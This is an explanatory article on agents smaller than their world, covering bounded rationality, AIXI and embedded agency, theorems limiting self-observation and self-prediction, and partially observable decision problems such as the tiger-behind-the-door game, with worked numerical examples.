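# Agents smaller than their world: limited computation, partial observation and the limits of self-modelling

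## What does it mean for an agent to be smaller than its world?

In decision theory and artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that chooses actions to bring about some outcomes rather than others, such as a person, a firm, a chess program or a robot. The standard mathematics of choice assumes the agent is separate from its world, with enough memory to represent that world and enough time to think everything through. Real agents are physical parts of their world and far smaller than it. They see little of it at any moment, and a full description of it would have to include them. Several fields study what counts as good reasoning under these conditions. Economists and psychologists study it as bounded rationality, and researchers on the foundations of AI study it as embedded agency. Reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a system learns from rewards, covers it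 under partial observability and continual learning.

### Agents, environments and beliefs

The usual formalism is a loop in which the agent takes an action and the environment returns an observation. For a robot that fetches boxes in a warehouse, the actions are turns of the wheels and lifts of the fork, and the observations are camera frames. The robot earns a reward, a number that measures how well things are going, for each box it delivers.

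*Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence* (Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues, 2025) describes the loop between agent and environment in a very general form. The history, $h$, is the sequence of all actions and observations so far. The policy is the rule that maps a history to the next action, or to a probability for each possible action. The environment is everything that determines what the agent observes next, given what it does. It is written as a function $\nu(e \mid h, a)$, the probability of receiving $e$ (an observation with its reward) after history $h$ and action $a$. The environment can be complex, and its response can depend on the distant past. For example, what the robot sees next may depend on where it left a pallet a month ago.

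An agent seldom knows which environment it is in. A Bayesian agent copes by holding a list of hypotheses, each a complete candidate environment, and giving each a starting probability, the prior. After every observation it applies Bayes' rule:

$$w(\nu \mid h, a, e) = w(\nu \mid h)\,\frac{\nu(e \mid h, a)}{\xi(e \mid h, a)}$$

Here $w$ is the weight of a hypothesis and $\xi$ is the weighted average of all the hypotheses' predictions. A hypothesis gains weight if it gave the observation a higher probability than $\xi$ did, and loses weight if it gave a lower one.

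Suppose the robot can take a short cut through an automatic gate. It has two hypotheses: the gate is good and opens nine times in ten, or it is bad and opens three times in ten. It gives each a probability of 0.5, so it expects the gate to open with probability 0.6. It tries the gate, which opens. The probability that the gate is good rises to 0.5 × 0.9 / 0.6 = 0.75, and the probability that it opens next time also rises to 0.75.

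To get from beliefs to a choice, the standard theory uses expected utility. The agent multiplies the value of each possible outcome of an option by its probability, adds up the products, and takes the option with the highest total. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry traces the principle to Bernoulli in 1738. Suppose a trip through the gate earns 10 points if the gate opens and nothing if it stays shut, while the long way round earns a safe 7. Before the trial, the gate is worth 6 on average, so a robot making a single trip should go round. After one success, it is worth 7.5. Expected utility over whole policies also takes account of the value of finding things out. A robot with a hundred trips ahead should therefore try the gate first, although it looks like the worse route, because there is an even chance that it is worth 9 points a trip.

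### AIXI, the ideal agent outside the world

Two hypotheses about a gate are easy to write down, but an agent that has to cope with any world needs a longer list. The most thorough proposal is AIXI, an ideal agent that the computer scientist Marcus Hutter introduced in 2000. Its hypotheses are all the computable environments, meaning those that a computer program could produce.

A list that long needs a principled prior, and AIXI's favours simplicity, measured by program length. This is based on algorithmic complexity, which *The World Is Bigger!* (Lewandowski, Ramesh and colleagues, 2025) defines as the length of the shortest program that outputs a given string and halts. A million alternating zeros and ones have a very short program, while a record of a million coin tosses almost certainly has none much shorter than itself. Switching from one programming language to another changes the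 complexity by at most a fixed amount, whatever the string.

AIXI gives a program of length $\ell$ bits the weight $2^{-\ell}$, so each extra bit halves the weight. In the warehouse, "orders arrive at random" might be a short program. "Orders arrive at random, except that shelf 12 is busy on Tuesdays" is longer, and if the exception adds twenty bits, that hypothesis starts out about a million times less probable. Evidence can make up the difference. Meulemans and colleagues recount that if the true environment is one of the agent's hypotheses (a condition called realizability), the total error of the agent's predictions stays below a bound proportional to the logarithm of one over the true environment's prior weight. With AIXI's weights, that logarithm is the program's length, so the agent learns simple worlds quickly.

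Demski and Garrabrant (2019), in *Embedded Agency*, a survey from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), write AIXI's choice at step $k$ as follows:

$$a_k := \arg\max_{a_k} \sum_{o_k r_k} \cdots \max_{a_m} \sum_{o_m r_m} [r_k + \cdots + r_m] \sum_{q:\,U(q,\,a_1\ldots a_m)\,=\,o_1r_1\ldots o_mr_m} 2^{-\ell(q)}$$

The formula is easiest to read from right to left. The last sum adds up the weights of every program $q$ that would produce a given series of observations $o$ and rewards $r$ when the universal computer $U$ runs it on a given series of actions. The square brackets contain the total reward along that series, up to a final step $m$. The alternating "max" and "sum" signs represent planning. At each future step, AIXI picks its best action, then averages over what the environment might return. The outermost "arg max" gives the first action of the best plan.

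No computer can carry this out, however much time it has. To weigh its hypotheses, AIXI has to determine which programs would have produced exactly the history so far. Some programs print a few symbols and then run forever without printing another, and Alan Turing showed in the 1930s that no general procedure can distinguish a program that never finishes from one that is slow. A computer could run all the programs in parallel and add each program's weight once it had produced the history. The total would approach the true sum from below, but there is no general way to tell how far off it still is, and AIXI has to compare such sums to make decisions.

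AIXI considers only environments that a computer can run. Since no computer can run AIXI itself, no world it considers possible could contain it. Demski and Garrabrant describe the agent as made of different and more powerful stuff than the environment. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Formalizing Embeddedness Failures in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, call AIXI a Cartesian dualist, after Descartes's separation of mind from matter. AIXI assumes that its policy is fixed from outside and that nothing in the environment can change it.

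### Alexei and Emmy

Demski and Garrabrant call such agents dualistic, and they explain the contrast with two characters. The first, Alexei, is playing a video game. He sees the game only through the screen and acts on it only through the controller. He can hold the entire game in his head, along with every other game it might turn out to be. He may be unsure which game he is playing, but he always knows what a given game would do in response to a given series of button presses. He doesn't need to think about himself, because he is not part of the game.

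Alexei has a function that takes button presses and returns pictures, and he looks for the input with the best output. Emmy has no such function, because she lives inside the world she is trying to improve. Her choice of action is one more fact about that world, and since she will take only one action, it isn't obvious what it means to compare it with the others. She is also smaller than the world, so she cannot store an accurate, detailed model of it. She is made of the same sort of parts as everything around her, so she can study and change herself, but things can also go wrong inside her.

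From this picture the survey draws four research problems:

- decision theory, or how to choose when one's own choice is among the facts;
- embedded world-models, or how to model a world that doesn't fit in one's head;
- robust delegation, or how to build (or become) a more capable successor that keeps to the original goals;
- subsystem alignment, or how to stop one's own parts from working against the whole.

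Demski and Garrabrant warn against treating these problems as separate. For example, a world much larger than Emmy may contain copies of her, in which case her inputs and outputs are no longer clearly separated. An agent's size relative to its world is mostly part of the world-models problem, but it also affects the others.

Lewandowski and colleagues compare three cases. In ordinary reinforcement learning, the agent may be smaller than its environment, but the environment has a bounded size, so an engineer can in principle enlarge the agent until it outgrows the environment. With AIXI, agent and environment are both unbounded. An embedded agent occupies a finite portion of the world's own state, so the world always has more capacity than the agent, and better hardware can shrink the gap but not close it.

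### Three limits, one warehouse

Emmy has limited perception, she has limited memory and computation, and she is part of what she models. These three limits usually occur together, but the warehouse example shows that each can occur without the other two.

For limited perception alone, put the robot's controller in an office across town, with unlimited memory and computing power, and let it see the warehouse only through the camera on the robot. The controller is no part of the warehouse. It can store every possible arrangement of the boxes and follow every plan to its end. It still doesn't know what stands behind the next shelf. Alexei is in this position, and so is AIXI, and neither needs a new theory to deal with it, because a Bayesian agent simply carries probabilities for whatever it cannot see. (The standard model is the partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP.)

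If the warehouse had cameras over every aisle, so that the controller could see every box, a controller running on an ordinary computer would be limited only by its memory and computation. If it directs fifty robots, each of which can do one of five things at any moment, it has $5^{50}$ joint moves, roughly $10^{35}$, to choose from at each step. If the warehouse has a thousand shelf places, each full or empty, there are about $10^{301}$ arrangements of stock, and no memory could hold a table with the best move for each. The controller has all the facts and rules it needs but cannot work out what follows from them. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models*, the web version of the survey's chapter on the subject, describes an extreme case: an agent might know the true physics of its universe and the initial conditions, and still be able to infer the consequences only very roughly.

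A smaller warehouse isolates the last limit. It has three aisles, one robot, cameras everywhere, and a computer inside the robot that can instantly answer any question about the boxes. At eleven o'clock, the computer must post on a wall screen the aisle where the robot will be at noon, but the manager has set the robot to read the screen and drive to a different aisle. Every forecast the computer can post is therefore false. If the same computer were in the office across town and kept its forecast off the screen, it would be right every day. Demski and Garrabrant give a similar example, in which the builders of an unfinished road read a map of it and then build the road to prove the map wrong. The problem in both cases is that the prediction is one of the causes of what it predicts.

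The distinction matters because the remedies differ. A better camera helps with limited perception, and a bigger computer helps with limited memory and computation, but neither helps the robot in front of its screen. The limits also make one another worse. Because the robot is part of the warehouse, a model of the whole warehouse has to include the robot's own computer, which takes memory that a controller in the office would not need.

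### A different theory or a cheaper one?

The study of limited agents began with people. The economic man of the textbooks, much like Alexei, knows his options, foresees their consequences and can solve any optimisation problem they pose. In 1955 Herbert Simon's *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice* proposed replacing him with an agent whose rationality fits the information and computing capacity that organisms have. One of Simon's examples was chess, where the player sees every piece and is not on the board. Even so, he estimated that a middle-game position has about $10^{24}$ legal continuations over sixteen moves. By looking only for clearly won positions, he could examine fewer than a hundred lines in each of two test positions. This was an early example of satisficing, or accepting an option that is good enough.

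Simon thus separated access to information from capacity to compute. He also came close to the limit on self-modelling when he remarked that part of what we call the environment may lie inside the organism's own skin, since its top speed or computing power restricts its options just as outside obstacles do. But he treated these as fixed constraints on a choice, and his organism doesn't have to predict itself. In a 1956 sequel, he argued that simple ways of choosing can serve organisms well because of the properties of the environments they adapt to. According to McSweeney, the phrase "bounded rationality" first appeared in 1957, in *Introduction to A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*.

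Embedded agency got its name and present outline much later, from a survey that Demski and Garrabrant published as a series of web posts in 2018 and as a paper in 2019, revised in 2020. They object that AIXI succeeds by starting with every possible world, including the true one, and eliminating those that the evidence contradicts. Emmy, their embedded agent, cannot store even one accurate hypothesis about her world, so she has no such list to start from. This objection differs from Simon's complaint about economic man, which was that the ideal takes too much computation and should be approximated. Demski and Garrabrant imagine a programmer who objects that nobody could ever run the theorist's model, and they side with the theorist, who replies that running it was never the point. Solutions to their own puzzles need not be runnable either. They grant that AIXI sheds light on whatever part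 of real reasoning resembles Bayesian updating over a good-enough set of hypotheses, but they call the remaining problems "different in kind".

How convincing this claim is depends on which limit the agent has. Limited perception doesn't support it, because AIXI already handles hidden facts. With limited computation, the case is arguable. The task could be described as approximating AIXI, but AIXI's definition doesn't say which approximation is best for a given machine, and that is most of what a designer would want to know. The claim is strongest for an agent that is part of the world it models. AIXI's formula maximises over the agent's future actions and doesn't assign them probabilities. The theory therefore contains no forecast of which aisle the agent will be in at noon, so an agent with less computation has no such forecast to approximate.

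Wyeth and Hutter tried the most direct way to repair AIXI. Their "joint AIXI" applies the simplicity prior to the whole history, so it explains its own actions as well as its percepts. Even in a trivial world, where each percept just copies the action before it, an adversary can pick a sequence of actions that keeps the agent from ever settling on the right prediction. Nobody knows whether joint AIXI, choosing for itself, would ever produce such a sequence. After a standard adjustment that makes the probabilities add up to one, the agent does learn to predict any deterministic environment in AIXI's class.

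## Can an agent contain a complete model of a world that includes it?

Joint AIXI is designed to predict its own actions, but no computer can run it. MIRI's *Embedded World-Models* argues that an agent a computer could run can't contain a model of the world in every detail. Such a model would have to describe the agent in every detail too, so the agent's model of itself would be as big as the whole agent.

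Several different obstacles could prevent an agent from containing a complete model of a world that includes it. The model may need more memory than the agent has. It may fit in memory but run too slowly for the agent to use its predictions in time. Or it may change the world it describes, and so become false once somebody reads it. These obstacles rest on different assumptions, and the argument about memory has a serious gap.

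### Counting states

Suppose the agent's memory holds $n$ bits and the rest of the world holds $m$ more. The agent can be in $2^n$ states and the world in $2^{n+m}$. Because the agent is part of the world, the world's state determines the agent's, but not the other way round.

If $n = 3$ and $m = 2$, the agent has 8 states and the world has 32. Five binary digits give the state of the world, and the first three are the agent's. If the agent's memory is 101, the world may be in state 10100, 10101, 10110 or 10111, and the agent's state is the same in all four. No encoding lets the agent distinguish all 32 world states, because it has only 8 states to represent them with.

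More memory reduces the ambiguity only if it comes from the rest of the world. If the agent gains seven new bits, the world also grows by seven bits, so each state of the agent is still compatible with four possible worlds. If the agent instead takes over one of the two outside bits, two possible worlds remain for each state. The ambiguity disappears only when the agent has absorbed both bits, which leaves nothing outside it.

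The count assumes that all 32 states can occur. Suppose the agent copies the two outside bits over the last two bits of its own memory. Immediately afterwards, only eight states of the world are possible, each with a different memory state, so the agent's memory identifies the state of the whole world. If its memory is 101, for example, the world must be 10101. But the copy has erased two bits of memory, so the agent can no longer work out what the world was like before, and its memory stops matching the world as soon as the outside bits change on their own.

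Breuer (1995), in *The Impossibility of Accurate State Self-Measurements*, proved that an observer cannot distinguish all the present states of a system that contains the observer. The result holds for classical and quantum systems, whether they develop deterministically or at random. *Quantum Information and Wave function Collapse* (2008) restates the reasoning. A measurement from inside maps states of the whole system to internal states of the observer. The observer's share of a state of the whole is its "restriction". If two states of the whole have the same restriction, the observer cannot distinguish them, and at least one such pair exists whenever the set-up is non-trivial.

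In the five-bit world, the restriction is the first three digits. There are 496 pairs of world states, and 48 of them agree on those digits. Breuer's theorem requires only one such pair, which is why its assumptions can be so weak and its conclusion is modest. In each of the other 448 pairs, the agent's memory differs between the two states, and the theorem does not rule out the agent distinguishing them.

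*Undecidable classical properties of observers* contains a separate proof that no observer can observe its own state perfectly. The paper leaves open the possibility that a second observer could check the first, but the second could not observe its own state perfectly either, and nor could a third.

How far the theorem applies in quantum mechanics is disputed, though the dispute doesn't affect the classical counting argument. Breuer held that an observer inside a quantum system cannot distinguish a pure state, such as a superposition of two outcomes, from a random mixture of those outcomes, because their restrictions coincide on average. *Quantum measurements, Information, and Dual States Representations* argues that the restrictions differ in the individual case, so the theorem's condition fails and the observer might be able to distinguish the two.

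Adding a component that monitors the rest of the agent does not remove the limit. In *Principled Limitations on Self-Representation for Generic Physical Systems*, Fields, Glazebrook and Levin (2024) use a generic model of physical interaction to prove a theorem that severely restricts self-observation, self-representation and self-control. Making the monitor more capable does not lift the restriction. In the five-bit world, a monitor made of two of the agent's three bits has only four states, too few to track the agent's eight. A monitor built from new bits adds those bits to what must be monitored.

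The gap becomes far wider if the agent wants to represent properties of the world as well as its states. Each yes-or-no property of the five-bit world corresponds to the set of states for which the answer is yes. The world has 32 states, so there are $2^{32}$ such properties, or about 4.3 billion. Even if the entire world were used as a single memory, it could represent only 32 of them. Cantor's theorem generalises this to sets of any size. Svozil (2016), in *Reflexive measurements, self-inspection and self-representation*, uses a version of the theorem to suggest that no system with more than one property can express all of its own properties from within.

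### Programs that contain their own description

When *Embedded Agency* was published online, some readers objected to the step from "part of the world" to "smaller than the world". One pointed to fractals such as the Sierpinski triangle, which consists of three half-size copies of itself. Every point of the whole has a matching point in each copy, so a part can contain a perfect picture of the whole.

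Another reader replied that this works only because a fractal has infinitely many points. An infinite set can have a part with as many members as the whole; for example, there are as many even numbers as whole numbers. But a computer's memory is finite. An 8-by-8 picture has 64 pixels and a quarter of it has 16, so the quarter generally cannot reproduce the whole.

The objection from computer programs is harder to dismiss, because it doesn't need infinity. Some programs, known as quines after the philosopher W. V. Quine, print their own complete source code. An English sentence can do the same:

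> Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks: "Write the following twice, the second time in quotation marks:"

A quine is an instruction that produces its own text when someone follows it. It doesn't need to contain an endless series of copies within copies, because it uses one piece of text in two ways, as an order to carry out and as material to copy.

Stephen Kleene's recursion theorem of 1938 extends the trick to any computation. Let $g(q, x)$ be any computable procedure that takes the source code of a program $q$ and an input $x$. The theorem guarantees a program $p$ such that

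$$p(x) = g(p, x) \quad \text{for every input } x.$$

A program can always include the instruction "take my own source code, and then do the following with it", so an agent's program can contain the exact code of a world with that same agent inside it. Demski and Garrabrant use this themselves in one example, where an agent program and a universe program refer to each other by quining.

A reader of *Embedded Agency* added that the agent's code may be longer than the code for the entire world, agent included. This is possible because the world's code doesn't have to contain the agent's code word for word. It can contain a shorter program that behaves in exactly the same way.

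The count from the five-bit world still holds, because it limits how many worlds have a description that fits in the agent. In any code, $n$ bits can single out at most $2^n$ of the $2^{n+m}$ possible worlds, or one in $2^m$. If the world outside the agent has twenty bits, fewer than one world in a million has a description that fits. An exact description fits only when the world is very regular, like the million alternating zeros and ones that a short program can print. Our world may or may not be that regular. The known laws of physics are short, but the starting conditions may not be, and if some events are truly random, a complete description has to list each outcome.

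In a very regular world, a short exact description of the world may fit inside the agent, even though a record of every detail may not. The agent still has to compute the details from the description. To find out which shelf is empty at noon, for example, it has to run the computation, and the intermediate results also take up memory. MIRI's slogan is true only of the full record.

### Running the model ahead of time

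In 1814 Pierre-Simon Laplace imagined an intellect that knew every force in nature and the position of every object, and could analyse it all. It would see the future as clearly as the past. Philosophers usually picture this being, known as Laplace's demon, outside the universe. If it were inside, even with the true laws, the true starting conditions and plenty of memory, it would have to finish calculating a prediction before the event for the forecast to be useful.

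Suppose a computer in the warehouse simulates the warehouse, including itself, exactly and step by step at twice the speed of real time. If it starts at noon, it should finish computing the warehouse's one o'clock state at 12:30. At 12:15 the simulation has reached 12:30 in simulated time, so the simulated computer has just finished and has the answer. The real computer therefore already contains the answer at 12:15.

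But the simulation is exact, so the simulated computer must also contain the answer at 12:15 on its clock, and the real computer simulates that moment at 12:07:30. The same reasoning moves the answer back to a little before 12:04, then to before 12:02, and so on towards noon, when the computer has done no work. Since every step of a computation takes some time, the starting assumption must be false. The argument works for any speed faster than real time. In practice, such a simulation would run much slower than the world. If the computer needs a hundred steps to simulate one step of its own circuits, an hour's forecast takes a hundred hours.

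This rules out only exact, step-by-step simulation, and many forecasts don't need that. *Laplace's Demon* (2014), a blog post about prediction and computing, mentions that anyone can know that the sun will rise in Atlanta at 6:54 tomorrow. A formula for the Earth's motion gives the answer without tracking atoms. The warehouse computer could likewise leave out its own circuits and assume that it will keep dispatching robots as usual.

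Complexity theorists have proved, however, that some problems have no such shortcut. A machine can solve them in a given number of steps, but no method takes far fewer. If the agent's own reasoning is a computation of this kind, the agent cannot learn its conclusion much sooner than by doing the reasoning, though an outsider with a faster machine could. Until it finishes, the agent is logically uncertain, which means it knows the laws but not what follows from them.

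### The map that the builders disprove

Speed doesn't help when a forecast changes the outcome it predicts. In the earlier example, road builders read a mapmaker's map and then disprove it. Suppose the road can pass a hill on the left or the right. The mapmaker knows the ground, the plans and the builders, including their habit of doing the opposite of what they read. Let $m$ be the side shown on the map, and $d(m)$ the side where the builders put the road after reading it.

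1. The map is accurate only if $d(m) = m$.
2. If the map shows the left, the builders go right, so the map is wrong.
3. If the map shows the right, they go left, so the map is wrong again.
4. There is no other map to draw, so no accurate map exists.

As with the warehouse screen, the forecaster isn't short of information, and a forecast kept in a private notebook could be correct.

Mathematicians call this a diagonal argument because of a table that Georg Cantor used in the nineteenth century. A similar table for this case has a numbered row for each possible mapmaker and a column for each crew of builders, where crew 1 defies mapmaker 1, crew 2 defies mapmaker 2, and so on. Each square contains that mapmaker's forecast about that crew. Every forecast on the diagonal is false, so no mapmaker is right about every crew, however long the list is. Turing's proof about programs that never finish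 has the same structure.

The argument applies to machines as well as to contrary people. In *Determinism, Counterpredictive Devices, and the Impossibility of Laplacean Intelligences*, Ismael considers a "counterpredictive device", a machine designed to act against any revealed prediction of its behaviour, and notes that it isn't hard to show such a machine is physically possible. If Laplace's demon has to reveal its prediction to the machine, and the machine works, the prediction fails. Determinism therefore does not guarantee that a perfect forecaster could exist within the world.

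*Laplace's Demon* discusses a very short disproof of the demon by Josef Rukavicka. A person asks a prediction device whether they will watch television or listen to the radio tonight, then does the other. The post objects that this assumes prediction is fast. If forecasting one day ahead takes more than a day, the person acts before the forecast arrives and so cannot set out to defy it. Even if the computing time grew only with the logarithm of the time ahead, that logarithm might have to be multiplied by $2^{2^{100}}$, and the person would die before the forecast was finished.

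The post also objects that Rukavicka assumes free will, when a deterministic world might make the listener forget the plan and watch television. A commenter replied that a machine that says "no" when it hears "yes", and "yes" when it hears "no", would work as well as a person. The commenter thought the argument shows only that nobody can make infallible public predictions on demand. Another commenter pointed out that the listener can't realistically defy some forecasts, such as "you will spend this evening helping your daughter out of her flooded house".

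Syrakos (2024) is more dismissive in *Free will and the paradox of predictability*, arguing that the paradox has no bearing on whether deterministic systems are predictable and demonstrates only the obvious fact that nobody can predict something while acting to disprove the prediction. This seems fair as a point about determinism, since an outside observer who keeps the prediction secret can still be right every time. But an embedded agent can't always keep its forecast from affecting the outcome. If it uses a forecast of its own action to decide what to do, the forecast can change that action.

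Even then, the forecast can come true, depending on how the world responds to it. If the warehouse manager resets the robot to obey the screen, every forecast on the screen comes true. When the response is gradual, there is often one forecast that stays correct once published. Suppose that drivers avoid a busy gate, so that a forecast of $x$ trucks brings $60 - x/2$ trucks. A forecast of 40 then brings 40. Wolpert (2007), in *Physical limits of inference*, criticises an earlier author for claiming that a prediction cannot take account of its effect on the person who learns it. He points out that engineers routinely do this in adaptive control, where a controller adjusts to a system that is responding to it.

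The road example leads to a paradox because the builders swap two options, and a swap leaves neither one where it was. Randomness can sometimes resolve this kind of paradox. In rock-paper-scissors, the same kind of paradox arises if two players each predict the other's move better than chance and play to win. It disappears if both choose each move with probability one third. Reflective oracles use randomness in a similar way.

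### Devices that cannot all infer one another

Wolpert, a physicist and computer scientist, turned the diagonal argument into a theory of anything that predicts, observes or remembers. He starts with the set $U$ of all complete histories of the universe that the laws of physics allow. A device is a pair of functions on $U$. The setup function $X(u)$ describes how the device is set up in history $u$, including the question it is asked. The conclusion function $Y(u)$ gives its answer, $+1$ for yes and $-1$ for no. A weather computer together with its programmer is a device in this sense, and so is a telescope together with its astronomer.

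Let $\Gamma(u)$ be some quantity that the device is meant to find out, such as tomorrow's temperature. The device "infers" $\Gamma$ if, for every possible value $\gamma$, there is a setup $x$ that guarantees a correct answer to the question "Is $\Gamma$ equal to $\gamma$?":

$$X(u) = x \;\Rightarrow\; \big[\,Y(u) = +1 \iff \Gamma(u) = \gamma\,\big]$$

This must hold in every universe where the device has that setup, and there must be at least one such universe. The definition is demanding, because a forecaster who gets a question wrong in even one possible universe, however unlikely, has not inferred the answer.

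Every device fails for at least one yes-or-no quantity. One such quantity is the opposite of the device's own answer, $\Gamma(u) = -Y(u)$. When asked whether $\Gamma$ equals $+1$, a correct device would have to answer yes exactly when its answer was no, which is impossible under any setup.

Wolpert gives the quantity a physical form. Suppose a computer in a deterministic, classical universe will display yes or no at two o'clock. The set $H$ contains every state the universe could be in at three o'clock if the display read yes at two. Someone asks the computer whether the universe will be outside $H$ at three o'clock. If it displays yes, the universe will be in $H$ at three, so the answer is wrong. If it displays no, the universe will be outside $H$, because classical physics never merges two different states into one, so that answer is wrong too.

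Unlimited time and memory would make no difference here, nor would a computer that could solve problems no ordinary machine can. Even if the programmer typed in the correct answer beforehand, the display might still not show it. This version doesn't require the forecast to come before the event, so the objection about slow predictions doesn't apply to it. The same reasoning covers instruments that observe the present and records of the past.

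Wolpert also proved that if two computers can be set up independently, at most one of them can infer the other's answer. Suppose two such computers, East and West, could each infer the other's answer. East would then have a setup in which its answer always matched West's, because it could correctly answer "Is West's answer yes?" West would have a setup in which its answer was always the opposite of East's, because it could correctly answer "Is East's answer no?" If someone chose both setups at once, the two answers would have to be both the same and different.

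This proof depends on independence, because devices whose setups constrain each other can sometimes infer each other. Under a stricter notion, a device "strongly infers" another if it can force the other into any setup and correctly report what the other then concludes, much as one computer emulates another. No two devices can strongly infer each other, even if they are not independent.

In Scientific American's *Within Any Possible Universe, No Intellect Can Ever Know It All*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson said it had always seemed pretty obvious to him that being part of the universe limits one's predictions about it. He doubted that Laplace would have disagreed, but allowed that spelling out the assumptions is often useful. The physicist Philippe Binder drew a broader conclusion in the same article, that physicists in search of unified laws can hope only for a "theory of almost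 everything". That seems too strong if a theory of everything means the laws themselves. The proof allows a device to hold the correct laws and rules out only its answering every question about what happens under them.

Wolpert remarks that the limits are often irrelevant, because people want answers to particular questions, not to all questions. For any single quantity, his framework allows some device that infers it. For example, the first computer cannot predict whether the universe will be outside $H$, but a second computer can, just by reading the first one's display.

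## How should an agent act when it perceives only part of the world?

The puzzles about self-prediction disappear if the agent moves back outside its world. The controller in the office across town is limited only by what it can see through the robot's camera, so it must choose actions without knowing the warehouse's exact state. Mathematicians have an exact definition of the best policy for this situation, but computing that policy is much harder than defining it.

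### States the agent cannot see

In the name of the standard model, the partially observable Markov decision process (POMDP), "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the present state and the action, so anyone who knew the present state could ignore the past. Kaelbling, Littman and Cassandra (1998), in *Planning and acting in partially observable stochastic domains*, build the model from six parts:

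- a set of states, each a full description of the environment at one moment;
- a set of actions;
- transition probabilities $T(s' \mid s, a)$, the chance that action $a$ in state $s$ leads to state $s'$;
- rewards $R(s, a)$, the expected immediate reward for action $a$ in state $s$;
- a set of observations;
- observation probabilities $O(o \mid s', a)$, the chance of observing $o$ when action $a$ has led to $s'$.

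The agent's goal is to maximize its expected total reward. If it acts forever, that total could be infinite, so the usual remedy is a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, which multiplies the value of a reward once for each step it is delayed.

Their opening example is a robot in an office building. Its wheels sometimes slip, and it sometimes mistakes a corridor for a corner. It may be almost certain that it is in the north-east corner of either the fourth floor or the seventh. A single best estimate with a margin of error would mislead it, because the average of the two would place it between the fifth and sixth floors, where it almost certainly isn't. It needs a probability for every state it could be in, and this list of probabilities is its belief state, $b$.

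### Updating a belief

Suppose the agent has belief $b$, takes action $a$ and observes $o$. By Bayes' rule, the new probability of state $s'$ is

$$b'(s') = \frac{\Pr(o \mid s', a, b)\,\Pr(s' \mid a, b)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The first factor simplifies, because the observation depends only on the new state and the action. It is just $O(o \mid s', a)$. For the second factor, the agent adds up all the ways of arriving in $s'$. Each way contributes the probability that the agent was in some state $s$, times the probability of moving from there to $s'$. This gives

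$$b'(s') = \frac{O(o \mid s', a)\,\sum_{s} T(s' \mid s, a)\,b(s)}{\Pr(o \mid a, b)}$$

The sum is a prediction the agent can make before it looks. The factor $O$ then corrects the prediction by giving more weight to states in which the observation was likely. Dividing by the denominator, which is the numerator summed over all states, makes the new probabilities add up to one. If the hidden state never changes, like the quality of the gate in the warehouse, the prediction step does nothing and the formula reduces to Bayes' rule.

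Kaelbling and colleagues give the example of a robot in a corridor of four squares, with a goal in the third. The robot can see whether it is at the goal, but the other three squares look identical. When it tries to move east, it succeeds nine times in ten and otherwise moves west. If it runs into the end of the corridor, it stays where it is. At first it is equally likely to be in square 1, 2 or 4.

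The robot drives east. The prediction step gives the four squares probabilities of 0.067, 0.3, 0.333 and 0.3. The robot doesn't see the goal, so the third probability drops to zero, and dividing the others by their total of 0.667 gives 0.1, 0.45, 0 and 0.45. It drives east again and still doesn't see the goal. The probabilities are now 0.10, 0.16, 0 and 0.74, so the robot is fairly confident that it is at the eastern end, even though it had the same uninformative view both times.

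The update uses only the old belief, the action and the newest observation, so the agent can discard its history as it goes. It can do this without losing expected reward because the probability of any future series of observations and rewards depends only on the present state and what the agent does next. If two histories lead to the same belief, every plan has the same expected reward after both, so the same plan is best. Statisticians call a summary with this property a sufficient statistic.

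A POMDP is therefore equivalent to a problem in which the "states" are beliefs. Nothing is hidden in this problem, because the agent always knows its own belief even when it doesn't know the true state. The reward for an action is the average of $R(s, a)$ over the states, weighted by the belief. If the agent's beliefs come from a correct model, they match the true frequencies of the states, so it can't earn rewards merely by believing that it is in a good state, although Kaelbling and colleagues admit that the reward function makes it look as if it could.

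### The tiger behind the door

The best-known POMDP is a small game from the same paper. An agent stands in front of two closed doors, with a tiger behind one and a prize behind the other. The agent gains 10 points for opening the safe door and loses 100 for opening the tiger's door. It can also give up 1 point to listen, and it hears the growl from the correct side 85% of the time. After the agent opens a door, the game restarts with the tiger behind a random door.

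Let $p$ be the agent's probability that the tiger is on the left. Opening the right-hand door is then worth $10p - 100(1 - p)$, or $110p - 100$. Before any growl, $p$ is 0.5. After one growl from the left it is 0.85, and after two it is

$$\frac{0.85 \times 0.85}{0.85 \times 0.85 + 0.15 \times 0.15} \approx 0.97$$

| Lead of growls from the left | Probability that the tiger is on the left | Value of opening the right-hand door |
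|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.5 | −45 |
| 1 | 0.85 | −6.5 |
| 2 | 0.97 | about +6.7 |
| 3 | 0.995 | about +9.4 |

A growl from the right cancels a growl from the left, so only the difference between the two counts matters. An agent that has heard left, right, left, left has the same belief as one that has heard left twice, and should do the same thing. The table also shows why the most probable state is a poor basis for action. That state is "tiger on the left" after either one or two growls from the left, but opening the right-hand door is a good bet only after two.

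If the game goes on for ever with discounted rewards, the best policy is to listen until one side leads by two. In a single round, it would be better to wait for a lead of three, because the third growl raises the value of the door by 2.7 points and listening for it loses only 1. Waiting for three earns about 5.2 points on average after the penalty for listening, compared with 4.0 for stopping at two. But it also delays the next round. Over many rounds, an agent that stops at a lead of two averages about 1.08 points per step, while one that waits for three averages about 0.98.

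The best action also depends on how many steps are left. With one step left, the agent should open a door only if it is at least 90% sure that the tiger is not behind it. Below that, it loses less on average by listening, which deducts 1 point. With two steps left, it should always listen first, because opening a door would reset the tiger and leave the agent with one step and no information about where the tiger is.

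### What information is worth

The value of a piece of information is how much it improves the expected result of the agent's best choice. Suppose the agent has to open a door. It expects −45 points without hearing a growl and −6.5 after hearing one, so the growl is worth 38.5 points. Listening for it reduces the agent's score by 1 point.

A second growl has no value to this agent because it can't improve the agent's choice of door. If the growls match, the agent keeps to its choice, and if they conflict, both doors are equally bad. The growls match 74.5% of the time, which raises the expected value to 6.7. The rest of the time they conflict, and the expected value returns to −45. The weighted average is −6.5, the same as before the second growl.

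The agent can now also hold back instead of opening a door, which means listening again and losing 1 point. After one growl, holding back (−1) is better than opening a door (−6.5 on average). If the agent can hear a second growl before it decides, it opens a door when the growls agree and holds back when they conflict. It then scores about 4.7 points on average, up from −1, so the second growl is now worth 5.7 points. Information is valuable only if it can change what the agent does, and having more options makes that more likely.

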